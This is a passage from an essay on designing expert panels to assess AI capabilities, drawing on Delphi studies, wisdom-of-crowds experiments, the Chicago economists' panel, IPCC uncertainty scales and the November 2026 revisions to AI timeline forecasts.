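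A later experiment found a smaller advantage for Delphi. Graefe and Armstrong (2011), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets on an estimation task*, gave 227 people ten factual questions. Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of individual estimates. It beat face-to-face meetings on two questions and did about as well on the other eight, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. The participants preferred meeting in person, which matters to organisers who want members to stay for years.

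*Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (Rowe, Wright and McColl, 2005) examined who changed their minds between rounds. Accuracy rose when people received feedback, and those who had been more accurate at the start tended to change less, which is what Delphi needs. But people in the minority also moved toward the majority's answer when it was wrong, whether they saw only numbers or written reasons as well. Anonymity had removed the embarrassment of disagreeing, but members could still see how many people were on each side. A panel that publishes its final round without its first may therefore present a mistaken majority view as a consensus.

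Reasons seem to help people judge when to change their forecasts. Rowe and Wright (1996) found that people who saw others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only statistics or nothing at all, but when they did change them, the forecasts tended to improve. A reason such as "I tried this on 50 invoices and it misread nine" gives a panellist a way to tell a well-informed majority from a badly informed one, which a median does not. Reasons can also expose double counting, such as when a dozen members cite the same trial.

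In the OECD's modified Delphi, experts heard one another's reasons, but none went back to change their ratings. An AI panel could avoid this by requiring every member to submit a second rating, even if only to confirm the first. It should keep the ratings from both rounds, since the first contains more independent opinions and the second may contain better-informed ones.

### When hearing other people's answers helps

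Experiments on social influence seem to contradict each other. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) paid 144 students to estimate facts about geography and crime five times each. Only some of the students saw other people's estimates between attempts. Their answers became more alike and they grew more confident, but the group's estimate did not become more accurate. Sometimes the answers bunched together so tightly that the truth was at the edge of their range or outside it, which would mislead anyone who used the range to judge uncertainty.

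*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports an online experiment with 1,360 people. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average estimate became more accurate after people saw their contacts' estimates. When everyone could see one person's estimate, the average moved toward it, so the average improved or got worse depending on whether that person was right.

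The explanation is the same as for Delphi. In the equal networks, people with worse estimates tended to revise more, so the better estimates gained influence. A famous member of an AI panel can break this link between accuracy and influence, because others may follow a famous name even when that person knows little about the capability. Organisers can hide names between rounds, but they can't stop members from reading that person's posts beforehand.

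Discussing reasons also helped in a much larger crowd. Navajas and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, asked 5,180 people in an auditorium in Buenos Aires general-knowledge questions. They first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers. Keeping the groups separate limited how far a mistake could spread, and people within each group could correct each other.

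Social influence therefore seems most useful when people answer alone first and can explain their answers, and when nobody is especially prominent. It is most dangerous when people see a stream of numbers and have no way to judge which deserve attention. These experiments used questions with known answers, and most participants were members of the public, so they are only indirect evidence about specialists judging AI. Specialists may be better at resisting bad arguments, but they may also defer more to a well-known colleague.

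### The changed forecasts of November 2026

In November 2026, after an autumn of major mathematical results that included a solution to a Millennium Prize problem, several prominent forecasters moved up their expected dates for very capable AI. An outside observer would have had trouble telling whether they were herding or responding to the same evidence.

In August, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario called AI 2027, hardly changed its forecast dates (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance that AI would replace human AI researchers before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought this likely in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Three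 days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had previously put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he now expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

The biggest single source that Lifland and colleagues named was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. After an 11-week investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that the company's use of AI probably explained most of the increase. Patel gave progress in mathematics as an important reason, but he also cited the METR assessment, and he thanked Thomas Larsen, who writes for the AI Futures Project, for help with the essay. The two announcements therefore shared a major source and possibly some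 of the reasoning. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, they would count as about 1.1 independent opinions.

None of this shows herding. Lifland and colleagues had published a forecasting model before the assessment came out, so readers can check whether the new evidence justified the new dates. They took METR's figures to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast. When they kept only the model's scenarios that matched this, the median date for replacing human researchers was February 2027. The earlier model therefore supported a large change, which the group could have made without copying anyone.

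It is less clear whether they should have accepted the figure of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, such a large effect by November had less than a 4% chance. An observation that surprising can mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. METR's central estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic had also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Forecasters outside the two organisations had to trust METR's reading of it, so an error by METR would have misled all of them.

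Other forecasters changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported only a minor change because he had already expected something similar. People should respond to shared evidence this way, with smaller changes from those it surprises less. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil still gave only about a 20% chance that AI would surpass human experts through an intelligence explosion before 2029. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. But without comparable forecasts from before the assessment, these cases don't show how much it influenced anyone. People who change their minds dramatically also attract more attention than people who don't.

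A standing panel could have collected much better data. Its members would have given private forecasts in October, along with estimates of how much AI was speeding up research at the time. After the assessment appeared, organisers could have randomly divided members who had not yet followed the news into three groups. One would read only the assessment, another only a summary of how well-known forecasters had changed their dates, and the third both. If the group that read both changed its forecasts more than the group that read only the assessment, other people's opinions would have had an effect beyond that of the assessment.

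That effect could still be reasonable learning, because a respected forecaster's change of mind is some evidence. To test whether members are protecting their reputations, organisers could also choose half of each group at random and tell them that their answers will be published by name. If the named members moved closer to the well-known forecasters than the anonymous ones did, concern for reputation would be the likely reason. Organisers could also ask members which evidence changed their minds. This would be especially useful if METR later revised its estimate, because members who had relied on that estimate should then change their forecasts again, even if the well-known forecasters did not.

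## What disagreement among panellists shows

Experts on a panel may disagree because they know different facts, interpret the same facts differently, or are answering different questions without noticing. Their disagreement does at least show that they have not all copied one another. The Chicago economists' panel, which the OECD wanted to imitate, has published its members' individual answers since 2011, and researchers have used them to study when experts agree.

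### How the Chicago panel works

The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business set up the panel under its Initiative on Global Markets (IGM) and now runs it through the Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets. Chicago Booth's *Clark Center Panels* describes three current panels, all made up of senior faculty at elite universities in the United States and Europe.

The original American panel had about 40 members. Its organisers wanted distinguished economists from the main fields, from different regions and generations, and from both political parties, according to their description reproduced in the blog post *Economists debate issues at new online policy forum* (2011). They argued that 40 opinions are enough to reflect a larger population if the sample is representative. But they picked the members themselves and took only senior professors at top universities, so the panel shows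 what that elite thinks. An AI panel built the same way could easily leave out the engineers and customers who use the newest systems most.

Each poll gives members one or more statements, such as "The US should increase spending now on roads, railways, bridges and airports." They choose an answer from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and may add a comment. Members who know the subject but find the evidence ambiguous are supposed to answer "uncertain", while those who feel unqualified answer "no opinion". An AI panel should keep this distinction, because many "uncertain" answers probably mean that the evidence is inconclusive, while many "no opinion" answers mean that the organisers have recruited the wrong people for that question.

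The Clark Center's *Extreme Weather* (2026), a European poll from September, has one chart that counts all votes equally and another that weights them by confidence. A table below them lists each economist's name, university, vote, confidence and comment, and anyone can download the data.

Weighting votes by confidence can reverse a result. If six economists agree with a confidence of 3 and four disagree with a confidence of 9, 60% of the votes are for the statement but 67% of the weight is against it. That would be an improvement if more confident members were right more often. But these weights, unlike those in Cooke's model, don't depend on members' past accuracy.

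Panellists' confidence ratings partly reflect personality and background. In *Views among Economists*, Gordon and Dahl (2013) studied responses to the first 80 statements put to a panel of economists. Other things equal, members with a PhD from Chicago rated their confidence 1.5 points higher than those with one from Berkeley, whereas being an expert on the topic added only 0.7 points. The panel is small, so a few unusually confident people could account for the difference between the schools. Weighting votes by confidence would still give those people extra influence in every poll.

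### Economists agree most where research is plentiful

Gordon and Dahl found a great deal of agreement. Only 6% of answers opposed the consensus, and 32 of the 80 statements drew no opposing answers. But their definition of consensus was generous. When the panel considered whether new Federal Reserve policies would raise growth by at least 1% in 2012, 54% disagreed and 41% were uncertain. This counted as consensus because nobody agreed with the statement. If every answer other than the most common one counts as dissent, the share of dissenting answers rises from 6% to 30%.

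Panel members agreed much more on topics that had been studied more. On topics with a large academic literature, they were 23 percentage points less likely to be uncertain than on topics with none, and 7 points less likely to oppose the consensus. Gordon and Dahl judged the size of each literature themselves, so they may have been quicker to call a topic well studied if economists agreed on it. But that seems unlikely to explain all of such a large difference.

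The most divisive statement was that cheap natural gas from fracking would significantly stimulate American exports of goods. Members split almost evenly between agreeing, disagreeing and being uncertain. The issue was not obviously partisan, but there was very little research on it.

Gordon and Dahl found no evidence that the panel's economists divide into the camps many people suspect, with free-market economists at places like Chicago and supporters of government intervention at places like Harvard. When they compared every pair of members, sharing a department or a PhD programme made almost no difference to how closely two members' answers matched. They searched for clusters and found only three or four unusual individuals. On statements where they expected believers in free markets to answer one way and critics the other, no group of members leaned consistently to either side.

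These tests covered about 40 people and 80 statements, so they could have missed a weaker pattern. Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy reanalysed the panel in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession* (2016) and found an ideological dimension in the answers that was related to members' departments and party ties. Both findings could be right, because economists can range from left to right by degrees without forming separate camps.

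Values matter more when a statement is about what governments should do. An essay from the World Economic Forum (2014) notes that economists broadly agree that fiscal policy stimulates an economy below full employment, but debate what the top rate of income tax should be. *Why do Economists Disagree About Policy?* reports an earlier survey of specialists in labour and public economics at 40 American universities. Their policy positions were more closely related to their values than to their party or their estimates of the relevant economic quantities.

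Ideology may also affect how economists judge a claim's merits. Javdani and Chang showed economists statements attributed to randomly varied authors, and the economists agreed less when the supposed author was outside the mainstream. Some of this could be reasonable, since a respected author's name is some evidence for a claim, though weak. *IGM, Economic Consensus, and Partisan Bias* quotes the economist Justin Wolfers, who defends the Chicago panel by pointing out that its members are ideologically diverse and still often agree on matters that divide politicians.

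Experts can also agree because they share assumptions that other people don't. *Economic Experts vs. Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) compared the panel's answers with the public's and found an average gap of more than 30 percentage points. The gap was largest where economists agreed most, and telling people what the economists thought did little to close it. Sapienza and Zingales suggested that the public doubted assumptions the economists had left unstated. Likewise, computer scientists who agree that AI can do a job may be assuming tidy data and a skilled user, while an office manager would not make those assumptions.

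The Chicago panel is therefore most useful as a summary of research that few readers have time to read. A panel on untested AI capabilities would often have little research to summarise, so most of its questions would resemble the one about fracking. Its organisers should expect more uncertainty and division than the Chicago results suggest. If members agree strongly about an untested capability, readers need to know what their agreement is based on. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, bases its confidence in a finding on both the evidence and the level of agreement.

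### Two panels with the same average

If 40 experts each give a statement a 50% chance of being true, their average is 50%. The average is also 50% if 20 of them say 10% and 20 say 90%. Reporting only the average would hide the fact that the first panel agrees and the second is split.

Variance, a standard measure of spread, can be split into the experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them. For a statement that is either true or false, the total variance is p(1 − p), where p is the panel's average probability, so an average of 50% always gives 0.25. Suppose half the experts say 10% and half say 90%. Each expert's own uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The remaining 0.16 comes from disagreement, since each expert is 40 points from the average and 0.4² = 0.16.

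| Panel of 40 | Average | Variance from members' own uncertainty | Variance from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 20 say 10%, 20 say 90% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 20 say 0%, 20 say 100% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

When half the panellists say 10% and half say 90%, one side has probably seen something the other hasn't, or has understood the question differently. Organisers can find out which by asking. More discussion is unlikely to help when everyone says 50%, because no panellist has useful information to pass on.

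The median is no safer than the average when a panel of 40 is split evenly between estimates of 90% and 10%. If one panellist moves from 90% to 10%, the average falls only from 50% to 48%, but the median falls from 50% to 10%. A monthly chart of medians would then appear to show a sharp fall in AI's abilities, when only one person had changed their mind.

### Finding the belief that divides the experts

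The Clark Center has polled its economists many times about the consequences of AI, but not about what it can do. One statement was that adopting AI would substantially increase the growth of income per person over the next ten years. Economists could reject this because they expect little from AI, or because they expect a lot from it but think companies will adopt it slowly, and their votes wouldn't show which.

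*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separated these beliefs. The study, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Respondents estimated how likely each scenario was, and forecast economic growth and other outcomes both overall and for each scenario.

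To see where the spread in the economists' forecasts came from, the researchers imagined drawing a scenario using the economists' average probabilities, then an economist, and then an outcome from that economist's forecast for the scenario. The table shows the four parts of the variance of these outcomes for economic growth and for labour force participation, the share of adults who are working or looking for work.

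| Source of variance among economists | Growth, 2030 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the economy, given a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy, given a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about AI progress | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about AI progress | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance came from economists being unsure of their own forecasts. Their disagreements were almost entirely about what would happen to the economy at a given level of AI progress, rather than how fast AI would progress.

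The economists' growth forecasts differed more because they disagreed about how AI progress would affect growth than because they disagreed about how likely rapid progress was. The middle half of the economists gave rapid progress a probability between 7% and 20%. The median growth forecast was 2.0% a year with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress, so moving 13 points of probability to the rapid scenario raises expected growth by less than 0.2 points. By comparison, the middle half of growth forecasts spanned 0.7 or 0.8 points when the economists assumed slow or moderate progress, and 1.6 points when they assumed rapid progress.

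However, the method understates disagreement about AI progress. Karger and colleagues had full probability ranges only for the rapid scenario and the overall forecast, so they merged the slow and moderate scenarios. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the calculation counts any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about the economy rather than about AI. The middle half of economists gave the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%. Moving 43 percentage points of probability from the moderate scenario to the slow one lowers expected growth by about 0.26 points. That is more than the effect of the rapid scenario but well below 0.7 points, so the main conclusion probably holds.

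It is harder to say how much of the remaining disagreement concerns AI's effects. Economists also cited trade wars, ageing and falling immigration to explain their growth forecasts, and the same part of the variance includes disagreement about these factors. Some may also have pictured different AI systems, because each scenario combined office work with robotics. Karger and colleagues thought this mattered little, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

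The result contradicts Cunningham (2025), who concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." The two conclusions may describe different groups of people. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have missed people with the most extreme expectations of AI, who are easier to find inside AI companies.

A later survey of such people supports Cunningham. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared staff at the AI company Anthropic with American adults. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups disagreed much more about what AI would be able to do than about what effects that would have.

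They also differed about how much time AI saves now. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic staff said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public. Anthropic staff may do work that suits AI better, or be better at using it. They may also overestimate the time they save, as the developers in METR's study did. A panel of economists and AI company staff could therefore disagree for different main reasons than a panel of economists alone.

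### Four kinds of disagreement about whether AI can do a job

A capability panel can separate beliefs in a similar way. Take the statement "AI can process a company's expense claims", on which 40 panellists split evenly.

Panellists may disagree about what the statement means. Some may be thinking of a chatbot that reads receipts an employee uploads, and others of an agent that logs in to the company's accounts and pays people. The OECD's experts on numeracy split for this reason, and it happens on the Chicago panel too. According to the Clark Center's record of his votes, the economist Michael Greenstone agreed, with a confidence of only 2, that leaving the Paris climate agreement would measurably boost American growth over four years. The median member disagreed. Greenstone commented that withdrawal by itself would probably have little impact, but that it was hard to separate from other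 efforts to remove penalties on carbon emissions. He may have agreed with his colleagues about the economics and differed only about what counted as withdrawal.

Some statements make disagreement more likely by combining a conclusion with a reason for it. The September poll on extreme weather asked whether the summer's events were unlikely to persuade people to vote for stronger climate policy "because" cutting emissions now would have little effect in their lifetimes. An economist who accepts the conclusion but not the reason has no clear way to vote.

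Wording can also produce agreement that means little. In March 2019 the Chicago panel rejected two statements meant to represent Modern Monetary Theory, an unorthodox view of government deficits. Bill Mitchell, a leading supporter of the theory, called the poll a misrepresentation and said he would have strongly disagreed with both statements. The vote therefore couldn't show what the panel thought of the theory as its supporters understood it.

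The 40 panellists may instead have different standards for "can", as in the negotiation example. If all of them expect AI to get 95% of claims right, but half require 90% and half 99%, they will split evenly. The Chicago organisers dealt with a similar problem in September 2022 by limiting their polls to two words for the size of an effect, according to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel*. "Measurable" means that the effect's direction is clear, and "substantial" means that it is large enough to matter for the behaviour involved. This makes the wording more consistent, but members still have to decide what matters. An AI panel can usually put a number in the statement instead.

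Panellists may also disagree because they know different facts. One may have seen the results of an unpublished trial in which an AI approved forged receipts, while the others have read only the developer's announcement. If that panellist is free to share the results, doing so could settle the disagreement.

Finally, panellists may know the same facts but weigh them differently. If the only trial took place at a firm with unusually tidy records, some will expect similar results elsewhere and others won't. More discussion can clarify this kind of disagreement, but often only another trial can resolve it.

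A few short questions can show which kind of disagreement the organisers are dealing with:

| Ask each panellist | If the answers differ | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Which system and task did you have in mind? | They disagree about meaning | Reword the statement and ask again |
| What success rate would count as "can"? | They disagree about the standard | Fix a rate, or report the share who think AI meets each of several rates |
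| What is the best evidence you have seen? | They know different facts | Share the evidence and ask for a second rating |
| How far does that evidence apply to other cases? | They weigh it differently | Run a trial in the disputed cases |

Asking all these questions about every statement would tire members and drive some away. Organisers could ask everyone for an estimated success rate, and ask the other questions only about statements where the estimates differ widely.

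### What to publish and when to test

A panel should publish a chart of all its members' estimates, so that readers can see whether they form one group or two. Beside the chart, it should give the number of members who had no opinion and a typical member's own range of uncertainty. It can also include the average, which organisers need for scoring, but not as the main result. It should report a confidence-weighted result only if seed questions have shown that its more confident members are more accurate.

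Breaking down results by profession would help readers notice when, for example, everyone who rates a capability highly works for an AI company. On an anonymous panel of 40, though, the members of a group of two or three could be easy to identify, so organisers may have to combine small groups.

Organisers should reword a statement when members have interpreted it differently, even if the vote looks decisive. They should then mark the earlier result as unreliable and not treat any change in the answers after the rewording as a change in AI capabilities. They shouldn't reword a statement just because members disagree, since repeated rewording could produce a version so vague that everyone accepts it.

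A new test makes most sense when members have seen the same evidence and agree on what the question means and what standard to apply, but still disagree on the answer. The size of the test depends on how far apart they are. If one group expects AI to get 97% of expense claims right and another expects 80%, a trial with 200 claims should produce about 194 correct results or about 160. Chance would rarely hide a difference that large. If the groups expect 95% and 93%, the trial would need thousands of claims to tell them apart, and the answer would change few companies' decisions.

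Before the trial begins, both groups should write down which results would change their minds. If they can't name any, the trial probably won't settle their disagreement, and the organisers should save the money or design a different trial.

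## The IPCC's way of stating evidence, agreement and likelihood

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a United Nations body whose volunteer authors assess published climate research. Readers need to know whether scientists' agreement is based on many good studies or very few, so the authors grade evidence and agreement separately. They give probabilities mainly for findings they understand well.

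### The two scales

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the system, which the IPCC also used in its sixth assessment. The first scale, confidence, has five levels from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by judging the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research are consistent. No formula converts the two grades into a level, and the level is not a probability, since someone can have very high confidence that a coin is fair and still give heads a 50% chance.

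The second scale, likelihood, attaches words to probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
| Very likely | At least 90% |
| Likely | At least 66% |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | At most 33% |
| Very unlikely | At most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |

Suppose the authors want to say whether people have contributed to the loss of polar ice. In simplified form, they work like this:

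1. They grade the evidence.
2. They grade the agreement.
3. If the grades allow it, they combine them into a level of confidence.
4. If confidence is high or very high and they can estimate a probability, they may choose a likelihood term instead.
5. They explain their reasons in the full report, in what the IPCC calls a traceable account.

*Climate Change 2021* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021) calls it "very likely" that human influence has contributed to recent surface melting in Greenland. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, and under the IPCC's rules it also implies high confidence. For Antarctica's ice loss, the report cites only "limited evidence, with medium agreement" of human influence, and gives neither a confidence level nor a probability.

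The Antarctic wording means that the authors knew too little to give odds, not that human influence is improbable. The guidance tells authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they don't know. A panel that asks every member for a probability loses this distinction, because a member who knows nothing about a capability and one who has seen two good trials with opposite results may both answer 50%.

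Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that authors write down their own assessments before any discussion, much as experts do in the first round of a Delphi exercise.

### How readers understand the words

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu 2016) summarises an experiment in which almost 11,000 people in 24 countries read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each one conveyed. One group could consult the IPCC's table of terms. The other saw the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The table below shows how many estimates fell within the IPCC's range.

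| Term | Words, with a separate table | Numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

People read the IPCC's likelihood terms as closer to 50% than IPCC authors intended. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. If an author means 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, a reader who understands 70% is left with odds of just over 2 to 1.

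Printing the numerical ranges raised the average share of correct readings from 27% to 40%. That is a good improvement for such a small change, but most estimates still fell outside the range the reader had just seen. Some readers may have let their own doubts about the claim affect their estimates.

The IPCC's ranges also don't match well with how people ordinarily use the words. Budescu and colleagues based new boundaries on how Americans use them. About 40% of British and Australian estimates fell within the new boundaries, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. *Lost in translation* found that Chinese readers' interpretations differed from the IPCC's meanings much more than British readers' did, so one set of boundaries is unlikely to suit everyone.

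The IPCC kept its ranges in 2021 and explained them in a footnote. Intelligence agencies have their own lists of probability words. An AI panel can avoid the problem more easily because its members can answer in numbers, which its organisers can publish.

### Ice sheets in the 2007 report

The IPCC's rules are hard to apply when a poorly understood process could have very large effects. If the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrated, for example, the sea would rise by 3 to 6 metres over centuries or millennia. In the decade before the IPCC's 2007 report, scientists saw parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than their models had simulated.

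*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) describes four options the IPCC had for its report. It could use the existing models and add a warning, publish several rough estimates, present its figure as a probable lower bound, or make no forecast of how the ice flow would change. It chose the last option and assumed that the ice would keep flowing at recent rates, which gave a projected sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the end of the century.

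The IPCC did warn that its upper sea-level figures would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 metres if ice flow increased in line with temperature, and that "larger values cannot be excluded" (quoted in RealClimate, 2007). Soon afterwards, individual scientists produced estimates as high as two metres.

Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. *A closer look at the IPCC report* (Solomon and colleagues, 2008) called this misleading and pointed to the written warnings. *Response* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2008) answered that people quote the numbers in a prominent table and ignore the qualifications, as they had with the figure of 59 centimetres. The IPCC had stated the qualifications, but an engineer who needed a height for a sea wall would have found only the lower numbers in the table.

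Brysse and colleagues see a wider pattern of "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for unsurprising ones, partly because they fear being accused of crying wolf. In February 1992, for example, NASA scientists warned that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was unexpectedly warm, no hole formed, and newspapers attacked the agency for causing panic. A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

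Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested to Brysse and colleagues that scientists' own best guesses about the climate were often more pessimistic than those in the IPCC's reports. A panel that writes joint statements could check for such a gap by publishing its members' individual estimates alongside them.

Governments may add to the caution, because their delegates approve the IPCC's summaries sentence by sentence. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, describes how Saudi Arabia's delegation objected in 2021 to the word "unequivocally" in the finding that people have warmed the planet. The word stayed in, but authors who expect such disputes sometimes leave contentious findings out of the summary.

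### Replies and later checks

Several scientists who wrote the 2007 report told Brysse and colleagues that they had made the best judgement they could with the information available. The simpler methods for estimating ice loss were new and reviewers had not yet checked them, so a preference for established research could have produced the same omission even if no one feared seeming dramatic. The IPCC has also erred in the other direction, projecting more warming and more sea-level rise in its first report than followed.

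Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes a check of the IPCC's 1996 report. The report projected that sea level would rise almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years, and it rose 9. But the report underestimated the contribution from ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so its other estimates together must have been about 1 centimetre too high. The total was accurate partly because these errors offset each other.

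Camargo's *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* found that regional projections agreed with filtered satellite data within their 90% interval across 96% of the ocean. The projections tended to overestimate the part of the rise that comes from changes in the mass of water and ice, whereas the least-drama thesis would predict an underestimate.

The IPCC's record suggests that a group writing a joint text may leave out what it can't yet model or document, which would include many untested AI capabilities. The record doesn't justify adding a fixed amount to every cautious estimate, and the direction of the error is harder to predict for AI. An academic may rate a capability too low for fear of repeating a company's hype, while a company researcher may rate it too high for fear of looking unimpressed by a product that colleagues admire.

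The IPCC has since changed how it presents extremes. In its 2010 guidance, it encouraged authors to describe unlikely outcomes with severe effects. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) explains how the 2021 report combined several methods of estimating ice loss, including structured expert judgement. The IPCC gave medium confidence to a range based on the better-established methods, and low confidence to a wider range that also drew on the experts' judgements and a disputed theory of how ice cliffs collapse.

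Suppose one method puts the middle two-thirds of its probability between 0.5 and 0.8 metres, and another puts it between 0.6 and 1.1. Both methods give at least a 66% chance that the true figure lies in the combined range of 0.5 to 1.1 metres, so the IPCC can call that range "likely" without deciding which method is better.

In its 2021 report, the IPCC also said it could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 if emissions were very high, as RealClimate notes. A later IPCC chart shows this extreme case as a dashed curve beside the likely ranges. This largely answers Oppenheimer's complaint, because people who look only at the chart now see the warning too.

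### Two international assessments of AI

AI now has its own assessment reports. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second *International AI Safety Report* in February. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) followed in July. The UN General Assembly set up that 40-member panel in 2025. The experts had full discretion over the text of both reports, so they did not need governments to approve each sentence.

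The Safety Report's summary describes some capabilities fairly precisely. For example, it says AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. It also lists weaknesses, such as counting objects in an image and recovering from basic errors in long tasks. The UN panel's summary is broader. It describes AI as having "expert-level reasoning in mathematics and science" and lists complex, multi-step projects as a limitation. Neither description gives a success rate, so a reader can't tell how often an agent must succeed to count as reliable.

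Both summaries express uncertainty in ordinary language, without the IPCC's labels. Bengio and colleagues call it "plausible" that AI progress will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. A reader could take that to mean that the three outcomes are equally likely, or that one is much more likely than the others. The UN panel writes that AI "may have reduced workloads by roughly 60%" when researchers screen literature in some settings. "May" could express doubt about the study, about the size of the effect or about whether it would occur elsewhere. IPCC authors would have had to explain which doubt they meant in their traceable account.

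Neither body asks its contributors to endorse everything. According to its disclaimer, the Safety Report doesn't necessarily represent any individual contributor's views, and its writers incorporated reviewers' comments "where appropriate". The UN panel has a mandate to document disagreements as well as consensus, but describes its report as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse on every point. These disclaimers are honest, but readers can't tell from them who disagreed or about what, which they could learn from a poll that publishes every vote.

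Readers also can't treat the two reports as independent confirmation of each other, because the same people worked on both. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also sit on the UN panel.

Readers can most easily tell the age of the evidence in the IPCC's case. Its 2021 report covered research accepted for publication by 31 January of that year, and governments approved the summary in early August, about six months later. One of the Safety Report's leading examples, AI's gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad, was seven months old when the report came out. The UN panel describes its evidence as the best available at the time of publication, but readers can't tell from this which models the evidence covers. The panel plans to update its report progressively and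 add briefs on particular topics.

AI capabilities can change a lot in six or seven months. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. If the Safety Report's half-hour figure was correct in February and that trend held, the figure would have been too low by a factor of about three to six by December.

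### Negotiation on the IPCC's scales

Take the first section's precise statement about an AI system that negotiates supply contracts by email. Suppose 34 of a panel's 40 members think it is true, and their main evidence is one company's unpublished trial. On the IPCC's scales, the organisers might write:

"The system negotiates small supply contracts at least as well as an experienced purchasing manager (limited evidence, high agreement; low confidence)."

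They couldn't add "likely" under the IPCC's rules, because a likelihood term requires high confidence.

The words "high agreement" could mislead readers. Suppose three panel members each gave a statement a 50% chance of being true and then heard about the same successful trial. If such a trial would succeed 80% of the time when the statement is true and 40% of the time when it is false, each member should move to 67%. The members now agree, but together they have no more evidence than any one of them has. A reader who assumed that each had seen a separate successful trial would arrive at 89%.

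Limited evidence is often less of a problem in climate science, because well-tested physics can give researchers a sound basis for agreement even when direct measurements are scarce. No comparable theory connects an AI system's skill at writing emails with its ability to notice a ruinous clause in a contract.

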